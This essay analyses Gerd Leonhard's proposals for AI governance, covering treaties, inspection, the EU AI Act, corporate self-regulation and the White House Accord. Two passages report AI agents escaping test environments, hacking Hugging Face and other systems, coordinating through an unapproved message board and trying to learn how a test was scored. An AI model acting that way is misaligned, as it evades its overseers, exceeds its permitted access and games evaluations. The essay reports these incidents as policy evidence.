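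Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, answers that people were just as doubtful about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The non-proliferation treaty can't be the only reason, since it came into force 25 years later. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites newer agreements on cybercrime and ocean conservation. These show that hostile governments still sign treaties, but neither required a great power to give up a technology that it thought might decide its future.

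Inspection would remain a problem even if the rivals wanted a deal. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. AI is spread through the civilian economy and the military. To check what a model is for, inspectors might need its code, its training data and details of how people use it, all of which a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that keeps military and civilian AI visibly separate, for example by running them on different hardware.

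Miotti replies that AI hardware is easy to see. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images. Scher estimates that perhaps three factories in the world make the crucial part of AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips as they leave the factory.

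Both sides can be right because they are talking about different inspections. Inspectors who count chips learn few secrets, but they would learn many more by checking what the chips are doing. The draft treaty requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for a monitored run, and the objection is strong against that requirement. Scher suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs very inefficient without requiring anyone to read the code, but he says the research is at an early stage. He also admits that a ban on research would be hard to verify. Leonhard's call for a council doesn't address any of these problems.

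### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear model for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to restrict who has access to powerful AI. As training gets cheaper, enforcing limits becomes harder and more intrusive. Limits also concentrate AI in a few organisations, so one failure or abuse does more damage. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as filters that catch fraudulent e-mails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

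A treaty that licenses a few large facilities might further concentrate influence over AI, which should trouble Leonhard. In his November 2026 keynote in Barcelona, he warned that AI could give "a handful of companies enormous influence". Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

They also doubt that defences can keep up with attacks. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders could eventually win, as with software, attackers may get the new tools first. Scher and colleagues find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They give plausible examples but no estimate to support that confidence.

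The Mythos case suggests that the two approaches can work together. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and Anthropic gave a group of companies early access so that they could repair their software. Restricting the model gave the defenders time. But the restriction helps only until somebody else builds a similar model, and Leonhard complained in April that most other companies would not hold back.

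Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Leonhard more deeply about AGI. They expect people to keep control of advanced AI by ordinary means, and do not expect a sudden leap to an uncontrollable superintelligence. If they are right, a treaty on this scale would be a very burdensome way to guard against an unlikely danger. Leonhard argues that such a leap would be irreversible, in which case better filters and software repairs would not help.

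### Whether it will take a disaster

Leonhard doubts that governments will act in time. He told Müller that only a large incident would probably change people's minds, such as a collapse of the financial system for several weeks or a long failure of air-traffic control that caused many crashes. He said such disasters would undoubtedly lead to a painful rethink.

History only partly supports him. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came almost 25 years after Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, yet the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. Countries also signed the Montreal Protocol, one of Leonhard's own examples, without waiting for a catastrophe. They acted on clear evidence of danger, signing it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

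In a smaller AI incident in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

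OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

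The break-in was far smaller than the disasters Leonhard described, so it doesn't show whether one of those would produce a treaty. The response so far has also been modest. The planned compact is closer to the memorandum he asked for in 2021 than to the NPT, since it doesn't limit computing or ban AGI. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and a duty to disclose incidents would give governments more evidence to act on before a disaster. Waiting for a bigger shock would be a poor plan, because the shock would have to frighten governments into acting, leave them able to act, and come before the deadline of about 2030 that Leonhard suggests.

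## His views on EU rules and on self-regulation by technology companies

A global treaty on AI would take years, but technology companies and the European Union are already making rules. Leonhard addressed the companies first. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study the technology's effects and agree on good practice. Wired's British website published Leonhard's open letter to them on 26 October. He revised it in January 2017, after Apple joined, as *Open letter to the Partnership on AI (take 2)*.

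In the first version, Leonhard called the Partnership "a welcome change" from the industry's usual celebration of disruption. He then compared its members with oil companies, writing that data was the new oil but that there was "little oversight" of what its owners could do with it.

The second letter consists largely of questions. Leonhard asked the members whether they would give up "some serious profits" if a project might do too much harm, whether they believed that people would inevitably merge with machines, and who would make the rules. He asked for a code of digital ethics, which he hoped would grow into "a global bill of rights", and suggested that the companies' next phase might require one. But he didn't draft the code or say who would punish a company for breaking it. A bill of rights binds the powerful even if they object, but members could leave the Partnership whenever they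 wanted, as the Chinese company Baidu did in 2020.

Leonhard also disclosed that in the previous ten years he had given talks for "almost all of the companies" he was addressing. His website lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Visa, NBC and the European Commission among his clients. He has therefore worked for both the companies he criticises and the regulator he praises. Readers should know about both relationships, though they don't prove bias and he has been very hard on Facebook.

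### Why he does not trust companies to govern themselves

Leonhard objects to technology companies' incentives, not to the character of the people who run them. He told Westernacher that he saw no "evil attitude" even in Mark Zuckerberg, just "a lot of confusion". In the 2017 letter he borrowed a line from Bertolt Brecht, "dinner first, then morals", to describe Silicon Valley's priorities. In *I will ensure that everything I invent, enable and sell* (2019), he reposted a passage from his book arguing that people who fund and sell exponential technologies are unlikely to want to curb their power. He made the same complaint in August 2026 in *Digital Ethics & AI Power*, blaming an economic system that rewards companies for releasing powerful tools, often without asking why they should exist.

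His other reason is that companies don't pay for all the damage they cause, which economists call externalities. Leonhard's example is the fossil-fuel industry, which sold fuel but left others to bear the costs of global warming. Suppose a product earns its maker €100 million but does €300 million of harm to other people. Society loses €200 million overall, but the maker still profits by releasing it. If a company holds back, it gives up the €100 million, and a competitor may release the same product anyway. A law can change this by making companies pay for the harm or by restricting all competitors equally.

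Facebook is Leonhard's main example. AIwire's *Ignore AI Fear Factor at Your Peril* reports that he discussed the platform's part in the 2016 American election at a 2018 conference in Las Vegas. He said that nobody had hacked Facebook and that its managers were not criminals. Customers had bought and run advertisements, which was "exactly how Facebook is designed". If he is right, the company could not have removed the problem without giving up some of the advertising business that funded the rest of the company.

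In the same article, Frank Bien, then head of the data company Looker, was more hopeful. He expected companies that use data ethically to win in the end, and pointed out that Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, was threatening to leave Facebook and Google. Customers can sometimes discipline a company in this way, but they have had little effect on Facebook, whose parent company's advertising revenue has more than tripled since 2018.

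Leonhard's other case, a planned smart-city district in Toronto, is weaker. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to fill a waterfront neighbourhood with sensors. In his May 2021 essay, Leonhard argued that the company, not the community, should be accountable for the social changes such tracking would bring. But Sidewalk Labs had abandoned the project a year earlier, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The public agency in charge of the waterfront had already made it accept a smaller site and drop some of its plans for handling data. The agency could do this because the company needed its land. Toronto is therefore a better example of public bargaining power than of failed self-regulation.

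### An oath for inventors

Leonhard has also proposed a promise for inventors and technology companies, modelled on the Hippocratic oath. In the 2019 version, they swear that whatever they invent, enable and sell is designed to increase "collective human flourishing". By 2026 he was calling it the Technocratic Oath, and in the current wording they promise technology "designed to be beneficial for humanity and the planet".

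The oath is hard to reconcile with Leonhard's distrust of companies. If they put profit before morals, they will probably put it before an oath too. The oath is also easy to keep because its wording covers only what a product is designed to do, not what happens afterwards. Facebook's founders could have sworn it sincerely, since they said they wanted to connect people and, by Leonhard's own account, nobody at Facebook set out to damage democracy.

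Doctors behave well partly because they can lose their licence and patients can sue them, not only because they have taken an oath. Software developers need no licence, so a developer who broke a similar oath would have nothing comparable to lose.

Leonhard may want the oath to be compulsory. At a conference in Zagreb, Leonhard (2023) said he wished to get all technology companies "to have to sign" it, although the video's listing says only that they "should consider" it. A compulsory oath would fit his distrust better, but a government would then have to define "beneficial" and punish violations, which amounts to ordinary regulation.

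An oath could still help employees who object to a project, because pressure from inside a company can work. In 2018, after thousands of its staff protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and then promised not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped that promise in February 2025, and no law prevented it from doing so.

### The Digital Ethics Council

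Leonhard's main proposal for outside supervision is a Digital Ethics Council, for which he has described at least two different jobs. In a passage from *Technology vs. Humanity* that he quoted in *Europe takes the lead on AI regulation* (2021), a global council would define the basic values of a digital society. He wanted these to be "a compass, not a map", strict enough to protect people but loose enough to leave room for innovation.

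In 2018 Leonhard told his Las Vegas audience that he had discussed a council with the European Commission. According to AIwire, this council would build on the EU's data-protection law and review the purpose, potential benefits and permissibility of AI as it came to market. A body that decides whether products are permissible would work much like a medicines regulator. It would need legal powers, technical staff and a way for companies to appeal, and Thierer's objection to making inventors ask for permission would apply to it.

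In his March 2021 paper for the European Liberal Forum, Leonhard went back to the milder idea. The council would consist of "wise, impartial and independent people" who would think about how digital technology affects society and what people should not automate. He didn't explain who would choose them or whether anybody would have to follow their advice. He also called for "no barriers" to inventing and selling new things, while asking regulators for clear boundaries against dehumanisation. Taken literally, "no barriers" would rule out any check before a product goes on sale, including the review he had described in 2018.

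The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Leonhard called it "a big deal", and in May he wrote that the Commission was "on the right track", even if its rules were complicated, painful and perhaps sometimes "overbearing". He didn't say which rules he found overbearing.

Leonhard's praise from 2021 was for the proposal, which changed a great deal in negotiations before the Council of the EU approved the final law on 21 May 2024, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* recounts. The praise does not show that he approves of the final Act or of later attempts to delay it. In the undated Westernacher interview, he says only that the Commission is "trying" to set rules, while the world as a whole has failed to put up guardrails.

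### What the Act does with his requests

Leonhard wanted to ban companies from using, for dubious commercial purposes, face recognition and emotion recognition, which guesses how people feel. The Act does only part of this. Its best-known ban on face recognition applies to the police, who may not use it to identify people in public places in real time except in cases such as a search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat. The Act also forbids anyone to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Shops can still use face recognition if they follow the Act and the EU's strict rules on biometric data. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons, but advertisers may use it on shoppers if they tell them first.

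The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The 2021 proposal also excluded military systems, so the law Leonhard welcomed never included the ban on autonomous weapons that he considers a minimum.

He also said the planned European Artificial Intelligence Board was similar to his ethics council, but the resemblance is slight. The Board consists of government delegates, one from each member state, rather than the independent thinkers he had in mind, and its job is to help countries apply the law consistently. A separate scientific panel of independent experts is closer to his idea, because it can warn the Commission about dangerous models. Neither body is responsible for deciding what people should not automate.

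The largest change since 2021 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The original proposal sorted AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk areas such as hiring, policing and border control. It had no separate rules for models that could do many jobs; negotiators added these later. All providers must now document their models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see these rules as a shift from reacting to problems towards preventing them, but question whether the rules are enforceable and will last.

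Leonhard has always asked for prevention, but the EU's AI Act doesn't ban AGI or name an ability at which development must stop. The amount of computing used in training that triggers extra duties under the Act is ten times the amount at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would forbid training.

The Act also relies on companies more than its reputation suggests. For most high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, the supplier checks its own product against the rules before selling it. Nick Clegg, who used to run global affairs at Facebook's parent company, now says AI developers can't keep "marking their own homework", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. He agrees there with one of his old employer's harshest critics. But he also calls the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT,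 which is a fair complaint about the original design but less fair about the later rules on general-purpose models.

### The Commission's new powers and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce those later rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

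Fines of that size would make companies bear some of the cost of harm, as Leonhard wants, but would do little about a permanent catastrophe. The power to keep a model off the market matters more for his purposes, as long as the danger appears only after release.

The first big dispute is about what happens before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

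The exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could plausibly argue that it planned only a sealed experiment. The Commission could also plausibly answer that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached other people's computers.

The outcome matters for Leonhard's position because the Act mainly regulates products, whereas he fears that an AGI could escape human control while its developers are still building it. If the lawyers are right, the Act would begin to apply only after the stage that worries him most.

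### Whether rules hold Europe back

Critics say the Act will prevent Europe from competing. GIS Reports' *The AI Act* called it arguably premature to regulate such a young technology and warned of slower long-term growth. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas and other large European companies asked Brussels to halt the law. Ekaterina Abramova of London Business School replied that their concerns about competitiveness were valid but that regulation was not inherently obstructive (Abramova (2025), in *Asimov’s assertions on AI were never more relevant*).

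The Commission made some concessions on 19 November 2025, when it published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would postpone many of the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In the preface to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, Asena Soydaş stresses that simplifying rules need not weaken them. That is true of clearer wording and less duplication, but a delay leaves people without the protection in the meantime.

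In 2020 Leonhard, in *The EU wants to set the rules for the world of technology*, cited figures from The Economist showing that the EU accounted for under 4% of the stock-market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, against 73% for America. The AI Act didn't exist then, so it can't have caused that gap, although other European rules may have contributed. Clegg blames a shortage of capital and a fragmented market. The Economist also noted that the EU provided about a quarter of Facebook's and Google's revenue, which gives Brussels influence even without large European platforms, but warned that protectionist rules would squander that influence.

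Leonhard says technology companies need regulation that is "not strangulating", and that growth is only one measure of success, alongside "people, planet, purpose and prosperity". In his November 2025 interview with Müller, he said Denmark was further ahead, with plans to legally protect people's digital identity and support workers who lose their jobs to AI. He said Switzerland avoids taking strong positions because it fears for its ability to innovate and has been too deferential to the United States. He thinks its two federal institutes of technology could help it become a showcase for balancing innovation and regulation.

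His examples don't fully answer the critics' complaint about costs to companies that build AI models. A right to one's own likeness and help for redundant workers may be good policy, but neither imposes many such costs. He offered no evidence that a showcase would attract investment. Meanwhile, in February 2025 the Swiss government chose a lighter approach, deciding against a general AI law and in favour of ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention and changing existing laws where needed.

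A better reply is that businesses value predictable rules. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, notes that Europe's legal stability looks more attractive now that American politics has disrupted companies such as Anthropic, and that Austria wants to draw leading AI developers to the EU. But he doubts that rules alone can replace American computing power. This is a problem for Leonhard, who argues in *2026* that Europe must now lead because the United States no longer offers a good model. Europe can set conditions for AI sold in its market but has much less say over AI that companies develop elsewhere and do not sell in Europe.

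### The White House Accord

The United States is now trying self-regulation, which Leonhard distrusts, on a large scale. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Despite its name, the Accord is not specifically about superintelligence, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

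Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are settled. The auditors may also hesitate to upset the companies that hire them.

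Outside auditing goes further than the promises of good intent in Leonhard's oath because an auditor can find specific faults. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. But companies' commitments are voluntary, so breaking them brings no automatic penalty like the EU's fines. US authorities might punish a company under consumer-protection law for deceiving the public about its safety work, but they would have to prove the deception.

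In *Where we stand today and where we must go*, published four days after the signing, Leonhard accused the leading AI developers of trying to "automate everything". He called it "the peak of confusion" to hand autonomous agents control of power grids, financial systems or weapons. Safety teams and auditors could make such agents more reliable, but a company could pass an audit and still sell agents for jobs that Leonhard thinks people should keep.

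The first audits will be the earliest real evidence of whether the Accord works. Hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a profitable model because the auditor objects. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were members of the Partnership in 2017, when Leonhard asked whether its companies would give up serious profits to avoid harm. If an audit led either company to postpone a major release, that would count against his view that companies can't govern themselves.
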